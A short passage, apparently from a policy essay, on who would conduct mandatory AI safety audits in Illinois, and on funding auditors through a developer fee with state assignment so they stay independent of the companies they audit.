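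It is also unclear who will carry out compulsory audits. METR has more relevant experience than almost anybody, but it doesn't take payment from AI companies, so it would have to change its rule, do the audits at its donors' expense, or leave the work to firms that charge the companies they audit. Illinois could avoid this problem by charging every large developer a fee, using the money to pay auditors, and assigning the auditors to companies itself. The developers would still bear the cost, but an auditor could displease one of them without expecting to lose the next year's pay.
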